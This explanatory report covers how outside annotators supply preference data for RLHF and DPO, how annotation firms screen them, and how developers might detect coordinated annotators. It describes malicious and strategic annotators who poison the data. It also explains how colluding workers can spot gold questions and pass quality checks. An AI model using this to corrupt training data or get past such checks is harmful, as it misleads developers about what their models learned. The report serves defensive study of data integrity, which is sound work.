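# Vetting outside annotators of preference data, and detecting coordinated annotators who appear independent

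## How do annotators' choices shape a model, and who supplies the annotators?

Preference data records which of two or more answers from an AI model a judge preferred. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train their models on this data to move them towards answers that people like. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, or labelers in some papers. Many are outside annotators, who do not work for the developer. The developer reaches them through an annotation firm, a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their work.

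A developer that buys judgements this way has to check whether people it may never meet are competent, honest and who they claim to be. It also has to detect when seemingly separate annotators are following one plan, or when one person is using several accounts. How much either problem matters depends on how a single choice affects a model.

### From one comparison to a trained model

After its initial training on web text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers first fine-tune it on written examples so that it answers questions, then use comparisons to teach it which answers are better. This second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates how such answers can differ, using two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly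 tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other sympathises before suggesting one practice run and some rest.

If an annotator sees both answers and picks the sympathetic one, the record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Both answers may be wrong, since the annotator only reports which is better.

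The developer next trains a reward model on many thousands of such records. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it puts out a single number, a score, in place of text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so a judge should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result because the formula depends only on the gap.

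Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores until the observed choices are as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A over B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. If ten of those 73 switch to B, the gap falls to about 0.53. In practice, a reward model learns which features tend to appear in preferred answers and uses them to score any text, rather than keeping a separate score for every answer it has seen. The vote for the sympathetic reply to the nervous speaker therefore also slightly raises the scores of sympathetic replies to people with quite different troubles.

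In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator needs to look at these answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the system that set the pattern for this procedure. OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts with human rankings, then used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels for the reinforcement learning. The training also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its starting version, which keeps its answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

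Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparisons were only part of the reason, since the contractors had also written example answers for the earlier stage. Still, a team of about 40 people shaped the behaviour of the whole system, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the stated preferences of those contractors and of OpenAI's researchers, not human values in general. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on automatic checks of whether an answer is right, but they still use preference data where no such check exists, above all for style, tone and judgement.

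Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, assumes that training aims to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each reward function then has exactly one best language model, so one can calculate the reward from the model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The rest of an answer's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer and the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. When this is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompt term cancels, leaving only the two language models and the annotator's choice. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs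 that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler and needs less computation than training a separate reward model, but annotators' choices act directly on the language model, and the developer has no separate scorer to test beforehand.

### The supply chain

The developer writes the instructions and pays for the labels. Lambert, who built an RLHF team soon after ChatGPT came out, describes a typical purchase in which the developer and an annotation firm agree on a long document of instructions and corner cases, and the firm then delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000. Developers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality, and some have had to threaten legal or financial action before a firm delivered what it had sold.

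SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational corporations, counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports from the same research that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Both counts cover all kinds of data work, so the number of firms that sell preference data must be smaller. Some firms are ordinary employers. A woman who worked for the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi told Arends that she checked in at an office with a biometric scan. Others run platforms, websites that give tasks to independent contractors and pay by the task. On one such platform, Outlier, which belongs to the annotation firm Scale AI, contractors log in remotely and the firm knows them mainly through their accounts.

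Annotators' pay and skill vary widely. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 that supply developers with coders, lawyers and investment bankers to write prompts and grade answers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker in India whose task was to compare two answers, for about five hours a day over three days. Other companies can come between the developer and the annotators. AFP (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, a subcontractor helping to train Google's Gemini models, had dismissed almost 250 people. Arends describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

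The supply chain tends to hide annotators and developers from each other. Contractors often sign confidentiality agreements before they start, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive big tech should be held accountable*, and may never learn who the client is. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation which found that Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks did not know it was a subsidiary of Scale AI. Developers, in turn, may not know who did the work even when they have the contractor's name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents that people buy and sell accounts on these platforms, and the buyer then labels under the seller's registration.

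### Four kinds of annotator

An annotator may choose the worse answer, or an answer that the developer would not have chosen, for very different reasons.

Careless annotators are tired, rushed or given tasks too hard for them. Working conditions can make otherwise good annotators careless. One contractor told bianet that her client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Random mistakes do limited harm. If 73 of 100 careful judges would pick answer A, flipping one label in ten at random lowers the figure to about 68, which shrinks the score gap from 1 to roughly 0.78 and leaves A ahead. Shortcuts do more harm because annotators who default to the longer or better-formatted answer all err in the same direction, which trains the reward model to score longer answers higher.

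Other annotators read both answers carefully and sincerely but have unusual taste. Some disagreement is normal. Bista (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning* that preference labels are judgements, and two reasonable people may differ over the same pair. InstructGPT's annotators, whom OpenAI had screened, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Whether an unusual label is a mistake depends on the role the developer wants annotators to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that published work tends to conflate. If annotators extend the developer's judgement to new cases, an unusual view is an error to correct. If they supply evidence about a fact, it is probably an error. If they speak for the public, it is part of what the developer set out to measure, and removing it damages the data.

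A strategic annotator deliberately misreports their preferences to pull the model towards a view they hold. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define this as labelling according to a made-up reward function instead of one's own. For example, an annotator who slightly favours one political framing, and would honestly pick it six times in ten, might pick it every time because they know the developer will average their votes with other people's. Each label is defensible on its own. The incentive to misreport comes from pooling the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting one Bradley-Terry score to people who differ is a way of aggregating votes, whether or not the developer thinks of it as one, and that such rules can reward misreporting. DPO has the same problem. Kleine Buening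 and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic annotator can be enough to ruin the result almost completely. This is a worst case in a simplified mathematical setting, not a measurement of a commercial system.

Malicious annotators want the model to fail, or to behave in a particular way chosen by them or by whoever is paying them. They do not care which answer is better, even in their own opinion. Research on this case usually ignores motives and assumes that an adversary controls some fraction of the dataset. In practice, the adversary differs from a strategic annotator in that the adversary's labels need not fit any coherent set of preferences.

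All four can leave the same record, in which the answer most people would have rejected wins. Where honest, screened annotators disagree in about a quarter of cases, one odd label is very weak evidence of anything. Suspicion has to rest on patterns across many labels, and usually on a comparison with other annotators.

### Two senses of independence

Comparing annotators works only if they are independent, which can mean two things. Two annotators are statistically independent if, for a given item, a mistake by one gives no clue about whether the other also made a mistake. They are organisationally independent if no person or organisation directs the labels of both; otherwise, they are under common control.

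Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, and any two of them agree on 68% of items. If one person with the same accuracy instead controls all three accounts and enters the same choice in each, the majority vote is right only 80% of the time. Agreement rises to 100%, however, so a manager who treats agreement as a sign of quality would think the labels had improved.

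The standard measures of agreement cannot distinguish copying from accuracy. Coyne lists the usual ones as Cohen's κ, Fleiss' κ and Krippendorff's α, which correct for the agreement expected by chance. They assume that agreement beyond chance reflects something real, but copying also produces it. Reward model training has the same weakness. It adds up a penalty for each label as though each were an independent observation, so three copied labels pull the scores three times as hard as one. Even a single honest annotator can violate this assumption slightly, because preferences can shift over a long run of comparisons, as Lambert notes of reward modelling in general.

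Annotators can be independent in one sense but not the other. Annotators who have never heard of one another may still make correlated errors, because they all favour long answers or all misread the same ambiguous line in the instructions. Accounts under common control can disagree over ordinary items as much as strangers do and still follow a plan on a few. High correlation therefore doesn't prove common control, and low correlation doesn't rule it out.

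Buying from several suppliers does not guarantee that they are organisationally independent. Outlier and Remotasks have different names and different workers, but both belong to Scale AI.

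## How much preference data comes from outside annotators?

No frontier AI developer appears to publish the share of its preference data that comes from outside annotators. Anthropic says that outside workers choose between answers for it, and OpenAI refers to "human trainers", but neither gives figures. The most recent useful figures come from research papers published from 2022 to 2024, and developers have changed their methods considerably since then.

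### What developers disclose

The most systematic check is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on what they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions. Three of these concern data that people made for the model: which five sources supplied the most, what instructions the developer gave them, and what pay, locations and protections the workers had. No question covers what proportion of the data each source supplied. The sample answer to the first of the three names an internal team and one outside vendor, and it would earn the point without indicating how they divide the work.

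OpenAI scored zero on all three. It submitted its own report on its o3 model, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records "Not disclosed" for each. The only mention of annotators is a line from the system card OpenAI published with o3, which lists information from users, "human trainers" and researchers among the training data. The trainers could be employees, contractors or both.

Anthropic also scored zero on all three, though its entry for Claude 4 gives more detail. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company gets human-generated data from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and withholds further details as proprietary. Anthropic also states that workers on outside platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so at least some of its preference data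 comes from outside. In the system card for the same models, Anthropic lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" as a source, again without amounts.

Disclosure does not seem to be improving. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions in between, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most developers stayed opaque from one edition to the next. A partial exception came in 2024, when several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, which amounts to publishing a share of zero.

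New disclosure laws have not filled the gap, mainly because legislators wrote them for other purposes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the summary's aim as helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Knowing which firm graded a chatbot's answers would do little to help an author find out whether the developer copied her book.

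The official template reflects that aim. Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a developer ticks a broad size band for each type of data, then answers yes or no to a list of sources: public datasets, licensed data, private data from third parties, crawled web pages, user data and synthetic data. Nobody audits the answers. The list has no separate box for paid annotation, and the developer gives no proportions, so Google's and Meta's summaries could be complete and still leave out the share of preference data that comes from outside annotators.

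The summaries are not very complete. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 published summaries and 46 models for which the lab found none. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C, and Meta's for Muse Spark got a C and a D+. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an assessment of Anthropic's summary, notes that the company named neither the services from which it collects user data nor the models that generate its synthetic data. Some developers publish one summary for a whole family of models. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Google for this because readers can't tell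 which data went into which model.

Two other documents come closer to the subject. The EU's model documentation form, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers how a developer annotated its data, but it is meant for regulators and companies that build on the model, so the answers need not be public. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a public summary of training datasets with a rough count of data points and the types of label, but developers don't have to state who applied the labels.

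### What the older papers reported

Nearly all of InstructGPT's preference data came from outside annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI. Anthropic also relied on outside annotators for the dataset behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), and found them on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

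Meta's figures are harder to interpret. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes reward models trained on about 2.9 million comparisons. Meta gathered about 1.4 million of these itself, just under half, partly with the help of vendors. The rest came from public datasets, including more than a million comparisons derived from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The people behind the public datasets weren't Meta employees either, so counting unpaid forum voters as outside annotators gives a much higher outside share.

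A year later, Meta disclosed less. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks the preference data down by subject, with general English conversation at about 82%, but doesn't give the total amount of data or the number of annotators.

Nvidia is unusually open with its preference data and releases some of it for anyone to use. Its HelpSteer2 dataset (2024) has about 10,000 pairs of answers, rated by more than 1,000 US annotators supplied by Scale AI. HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has more than 40,000 comparisons. Outside annotators labelled both datasets, but a public dataset is only part of what goes into a finished model.

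### What now competes with outside annotators

The biggest change is AI feedback, in which a language model instead of a person picks the better answer. The developer gives the judge model a prompt, two answers and usually some written criteria, and records its choice as it would record an annotator's. Coyne notes that in early studies this matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks, at much lower cost. In Constitutional AI, one version of this method, the judge applies a written list of principles. Anthropic used Constitutional AI alongside human feedback for Claude 4, but has not published how much each contributed. According to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a newsletter published by DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on data from other models and tuned it to follow a constitution, but disclosed little else about its methods.

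The automatic checks used for mathematics and code need no preference pairs, so they could make preference data less important to the model without reducing the share that comes from outside annotators. That share could stay at 100% if outside annotators label every remaining pair.

Most professional work has no such test, and developers now pay experts to write one. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), draws on interviews with more than 30 people who do this work. Many write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Others grade the rubrics, judge a chatbot's answers against them, or use them to write an ideal answer. A former content marketer joined a project for the annotation firm Mercor in which several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task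 took hours.

Counting preference labels misses the outside judgement that comes in through rubrics. Suppose a contractor spends five hours writing a rubric, and a model then uses it to grade 1,000 answers. The contractor has produced no preference labels, but all 1,000 scores are based on her idea of a good answer. A developer could truthfully report that it had cut outside preference labels to almost nothing, even if it was spending more than ever on outside judgement.

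Users also produce preference data, without pay, when they click thumbs up or down or choose between two answers in a chat window. Maynard found that OpenAI and Meta both tick the box for user data, which in OpenAI's case comes from products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Anthropic includes data from users who have opted in. We can't tell from this how much of the user data consists of ratings, because the same box also covers ordinary conversations. In-house teams do some of the work too. Anthropic, for example, mentions internal data generation.

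### Why one dataset has several shares

A made-up example shows how far the answers can differ. A developer trains on 1,000,000 preference pairs, of which a model judged 700,000, outside annotators judged 200,000, and staff and users judged 100,000. By simple count, outside annotators judged 20% of the pairs.

However, the judge model learned its standards from training data that may also have come from outside annotators. Suppose the developer trained it on 50,000 earlier comparisons, and outside annotators made 40,000 (80%) of them. If they get credit for 80% of the judge's 700,000 choices, that adds 560,000 pairs to the 200,000 they judged directly.

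| What is counted (hypothetical developer) | Outside share |
| --- | --- |
| All pairs, by who judged them directly | 20% |
| Only pairs that people judged | 67% |
| All pairs, with the judge's choices credited to the people who trained it | 76% |

The last figure would be 90% if outside annotators had made all of the judge's training comparisons, and 20% if they had made none. A comparison used to train the judge also affects more pairs, on average, than an ordinary label, which decides only one. The judge made 14 choices for every comparison in its training set of 50,000.

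The 76% is probably too high as an estimate of influence. Coyne points out that a model acting as judge also draws on what it learned from its initial training text and on the principles the developer wrote for it. Nobody has a good method for dividing credit among these influences. The direct count is probably too low, because it treats the judge as though outside annotators had no influence on it.

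Nvidia reported in 2024 that it had used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples to align its Nemotron-4 340B model, and that it had generated more than 98% of the fine-tuning data synthetically. About half of the human examples were HelpSteer2 comparisons, which came from outside annotators. Nvidia trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to help choose the winners among synthetic answers, so the outside annotators' judgments helped shape much of the synthetic data too. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a practitioner who trains models on reasoning data says more generally that labs now use a lot of synthetic data, but that it derives originally from data made by paid contractors.

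AI feedback can also be miscounted as human. One contractor told 凤凰网 that after her time allowance fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots for help with prompts she was supposed to write herself. The firms forbid this, and their employees describe filtering out AI-generated text as a constant battle. If a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better and enters its choice, the developer records a human label but has bought feedback from an AI model it didn't choose.

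### How many people stand behind the labels

A 20% share could be the work of twenty people or two thousand. In the hypothetical dataset, 2,000 outside annotators working equally would each supply 100 of the 200,000 outside labels. If 20 people supplied 80% of those labels, each would supply 8,000, or 0.8% of the entire million-pair dataset, and one person's habits or intentions would affect the data far more.

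Bai and colleagues wrote that their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people, accounted for about 80% of the data. This figure describes the early pool on Mechanical Turk, when Anthropic was deciding which workers to evaluate and keep. Anthropic then kept working with a selected group and hired more people through Upwork. The figure is good evidence that a few people can dominate an open pool, but it doesn't measure how concentrated the work was in the finished dataset.

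A single number can summarise this kind of concentration. If annotator i made a fraction s(i) of the labels, then

effective number of annotators = 1/(s(1)² + s(2)² + ... + s(n)²)

If n people each contribute the same number of labels, the formula gives n. Suppose instead that 20 workers each made 4% of the labels and another 200 people, a number invented for this example, equally shared the remaining 20%. The formula then gives about 31, although 220 people contributed. Squaring each person's share makes the heavy contributors dominate the sum, which suits a developer worried about one person's influence.

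The way annotation firms hand out tasks may encourage such patterns. A Mercor worker described managers announcing new tasks at short notice, after which everyone in the chat channel rushed to claim them while a progress bar ran down to zero. This system gives more of the labels to people who are always online and work fast, whether or not they annotate well. It would also favour someone with several accounts open at once.

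A developer needs to calculate the effective number of firms as well as of people. HelpSteer2 had more than 1,000 annotators but only one supplier, so its effective number of firms was 1. Both calculations depend on accurate records. Developers usually see accounts, so if one person controls ten of them, the formula overestimates the number of people. InstructGPT had 40 contractors, so its effective number of people was at most 40. No developer appears to publish even a headcount for current frontier models.

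### The size of the workforce

Estimates of the workforce cover all kinds of data work, including drawing outlines around pedestrians for self-driving cars. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an AFP report by Rojas, describes millions of workers worldwide. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, told Rojas that most live in low-wage countries, although the industry is growing in America and Europe. The number who compare chatbot answers must be much smaller, but nobody seems to have counted them.

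Annotation firms publish larger and more precise figures about their own workforces. Mercor claims that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with university degrees, including master's degrees and doctorates. No one has independently checked either figure. They also seem to measure different things, since Mercor's is weekly and Scale's may include everyone who has ever registered, which could be many times its active workforce. Neither firm separates preference labelling from other tasks.

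Market estimates are no better guide. Rojas cites the consultancy Grand View Research, which valued the data-labelling market at $3.8 billion in 2024. Arends cites another consultancy, Global Insight Services, which valued it at $1.2 billion for the same year. These figures differ by a factor of about three, so an estimate of the part devoted to preference data would be little more than a guess.

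Even an accurate headcount would soon be out of date. Meta ended its contract with Sama in Nairobi in April 2026, and Sama laid off more than 1,000 people. The content marketer's first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined and never resumed. A few days later Mercor offered her another, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

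## How are annotators screened, and what does each check prove?

Annotation firms can verify fairly well that an applicant is a real person and can do the work. They have much weaker evidence about whether the applicant intends to label honestly, who will be using the account next month, and whether two annotators are working together. Extra checks often add little evidence on these points because most of them test identity or skill again.

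Platforms screen people remotely and quickly. According to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*, general onboarding takes 30 to 90 minutes, including the identity check and the first skill screenings. Each project then has its own assessment.

### Identity documents, phones, tax forms and locations

An Outlier applicant needs a valid identity document, a mobile phone from their country of residence, a CV and a LinkedIn profile. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier and the firm's other contributor platforms, applicants may also have to send a picture of the document along with selfies, video or audio. Scale AI and its service providers, such as the identity verification company Persona, use these to measure the applicant's face.

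If the face matches the document, the firm has good evidence that a real person with that name was in front of the camera, but no evidence of who does the labelling afterwards. Scale AI may repeat the check at regular intervals, which makes it riskier to hand an account to someone else. Between checks, the firm still has to assume that the registered person is doing the work, and the trade in accounts that AlgorithmWatch documented shows that this isn't always true.

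Scale AI seems to have tightened its identity checks. The July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) mentioned proof of identity only "in certain instances" and didn't mention measuring faces. But both policies are legal notices of what the firm may do, so we can't tell from them how many annotators have been through a face check.

A working phone number shows that the applicant controls a line, and it adds a small cost to opening many accounts. Tax records show who is paid, but that person may not be the one who labels. Scale AI receives tax documents, including taxpayer numbers, from its payment processor. The firm also logs IP addresses, which indicate roughly where a connection appears to come from, along with device types and identifiers.

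These records provide little evidence of one applicant's honesty. They are more useful for comparing accounts, because two accounts with the same taxpayer number or device may belong to one person. The accounts may also belong to a couple who share a laptop, so a match is a reason to look further.

A business partner of Scale AI can set up annotator accounts for its own people. Scale AI then collects the information that the partner already holds, and the partner's administrator may control the information in those accounts. What Scale AI knows about these annotators may therefore depend partly on how well the partner checked them.

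Scale AI may share an annotator's name, location and qualifications with a customer, such as an AI developer, or confirm that it has verified the annotator's identity. A developer that gets only this confirmation relies on a check it did not see.

### Interviews and background checks

Applicants to Mercor may first have to be interviewed by an AI. A content marketer interviewed by 凤凰网 turned on her camera and spoke to a voice-only AI interviewer called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her CV. An interview like this gives the firm some evidence that the applicant speaks the language well and knows the field she claims to know, but little evidence of how carefully she would compare two chatbot answers.

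Her job offer arrived a few weeks later. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. Scale AI's privacy policy refers to background checks that contributors opt into, whose results come from an outside screening company.

Background checks typically look for criminal convictions or false claims about past jobs and degrees. A dishonest applicant who has never been caught will pass, and so will an honest one who is bribed or threatened after being hired.

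These checks also don't reveal which annotators know each other. Outlier encourages its contributors to refer friends and colleagues whose expertise they can vouch for. This is a sensible way to find good people, since a referral carries information that a CV doesn't. But it also makes social ties between annotators normal, so a firm can't treat those ties alone as a warning sign.

### Skills tests and trial tasks

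Next, the firm or the developer tests whether the applicant can do the work. At Outlier, applicants complete skill screenings in their areas of expertise, then read a project's guidelines and complete assessment tasks before they can do paid work. Outlier's public description doesn't give pass marks, but two older accounts from developers are more precise.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted annotators who were good at noticing sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text. Its researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers for sensitivity and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also measured agreement on rankings of several answers to one prompt. Candidates then wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. They were also asked for which topics or cultural groups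 they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and 6 out of 7 on the writing, but used judgement to make the final choice.

Meta's procedure for Llama 2 had four tests, which *Llama 2* (2023) sets out in an appendix:

| Test | Content | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style | Not given |
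| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and answer ranking, with two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria; 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Manual review by Meta |

Some of the people who labelled preference data may not have taken these tests. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their alignment work, treats them as tests for people who wrote example answers and finds no comparable information in Meta's follow-up work. But Meta introduced the tests to select annotators for its "different data collection tasks", and two of the four included ranking, so preference annotators may well have taken them too.

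Even a well-designed test of this length often rejects better candidates and admits weaker ones. To pass Meta's third test, a candidate had to match the team's answers on at least 27 of 31 questions. If each question is an independent draw, a candidate who would agree with the team on 90% of a very large set of similar questions would pass about 81% of the time, and one who would agree on 80% would pass about 23% of the time. Further tests and trial tasks reduce these errors because they add more questions.

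Adding more questions to a screening test doesn't reveal a candidate's intent. To pass, a candidate has to know which answers the developer prefers, and a malicious candidate needs the same knowledge to pick wrong answers on purpose. A hard test may therefore select for people who could do subtle damage as well as people who will do good work. Passing proves only that a candidate can give the expected answers when they count towards getting the job.

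A test that selects annotators who agree with staff makes sense if their role is to extend the developer's own judgement. But Coyne argues that annotators meant to speak for the public should be a random or representative sample, which such a test would distort.

### Monitoring software

Once work starts, firms can check what annotators do as well as what they say about themselves. Mercor's monitoring program, Insightful, records working time to the second and tracks what happens on the computer. An annotator who doesn't type for a few minutes sees a question about whether they have been working, and Mercor may not pay for time the software classes as unproductive. Firms told 凤凰网 that they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI.

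Scale AI has a similar tool for some projects on its Outlier platform. Outlier's August 2026 terms allow the tool to take screenshots about once a minute and sometimes record video of the screen, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) ("They train AI, but someone is watching them too"). It runs only during working sessions, while screen sharing is on.

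A log like this is decent evidence that someone was active at that computer, and a screenshot may show a chatbot open in another window. Neither can show whether the person read both answers carefully or why they chose one over the other, so a malicious annotator's log could look the same as a diligent one's.

The log may not accurately record effort. A television writer told 凤凰网 that he was so afraid of losing his place on a project that he switched Insightful off while he read the instructions. If he ran over the allotted time, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay, so his log made him look faster than he was. If many annotators do this, managers who base time limits on the logs will set them too low, which puts more pressure on everyone. The contractor who secretly asked chatbots for help left the same kind of gap in her log, so a gap can come from unpaid work or from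 cheating.

### Gold questions

Gold questions test the labels themselves. The developer or the firm mixes in tasks whose answers it already knows, without telling annotators which they are, and tracks how often each annotator gets them right.

Gold questions are good at catching annotators who don't read the tasks. Someone who picks between two answers at random has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten gold questions right. Gold questions are much worse at catching rare, deliberate errors. An annotator who deliberately picks the wrong answer on 2% of tasks, without knowing which tasks are gold, would still get through 20 gold questions without a deliberate error about two times in three.

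The true odds of catching such a person may be lower, because a gold question needs an answer beyond reasonable dispute, and questions of tone or politics rarely have one. A malicious annotator who cares about only one contested subject and labels everything else honestly will score very well on gold questions about other subjects. Adding gold questions on the contested subject would help a little, but as Coyne points out, the developer would then be testing whether annotators agree with its own view.

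Annotators can also learn to recognise gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) found that crowdworkers who pool their knowledge can identify which questions are likely to be gold, because a requester has a limited supply and has to reuse them. A coordinated group, which the check most needs to catch, can therefore pass it, although a careless annotator working alone still fails. The study looked at a commercial platform for small online tasks, so the result may not carry over to projects where each task takes hours.

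### Agreement and consistency scores

Agreement scores need no answer key. The firm has several annotators judge the same items and checks who often differs from the rest. A high score shows that an annotator reads the task much as the others do, but it doesn't show whether the annotator is accurate or copying. Coyne adds that the check is suitable only where annotators should converge on one standard, not where they represent a varied public.

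*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) reviews 257 papers on how to get good work from online crowds. It lists identity, credentials and experience as qualities of the individual worker, but the absence of collusion as a quality of the group. This distinction helps explain why vetting people one at a time works so badly against coordinated annotators. Each may be a real, skilled person with a clean record, and the problem lies in how their labels relate to one another.

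A consistency score compares an annotator's answers with each other. The simplest version shows the same item twice, far enough apart that the annotator is unlikely to remember it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

In PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think that in many such cases the person has no real preference and gives a number because the form requires one. They report inconsistencies even among annotators who pass attention checks, so a low consistency score doesn't prove that someone is careless. A high score doesn't prove good faith either, because an annotator following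 a fixed plan might be more consistent than anyone else in the pool.

### How a filter changes the labels

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing weak annotators changed the direction of the labels as well as making them less noisy.

They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which American annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Few of the prompts were close copies of one another, so the researchers needed a less direct measure of consistency. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, using three language models and keeping only the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

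inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same size from the same annotator's ratings

If an annotator's ratings of privacy prompts have a variance of 300, and random sets of their ratings have a variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that they treat privacy prompts as a group. A ratio near 1 means their ratings within the theme are about as scattered as their ratings in general.

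The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Across all annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm rating was -0.65, so less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful.

To see whether this would change a final label, they simulated a project with five annotators per prompt and took the majority view on whether the prompt scored above or below 50. Compared with drawing from all the annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the majority label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

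The paper gives a larger headline figure of 18.6% for the share of prompts whose label flips when inconsistent annotators are filtered out. It isn't clear how this fits with the counts of 17 and 11, but they add up to 28, or 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the headline figure may combine two separate comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent half of annotators changed about 11% of labels on its own, which is still a lot for a step that many developers would regard as routine cleaning.

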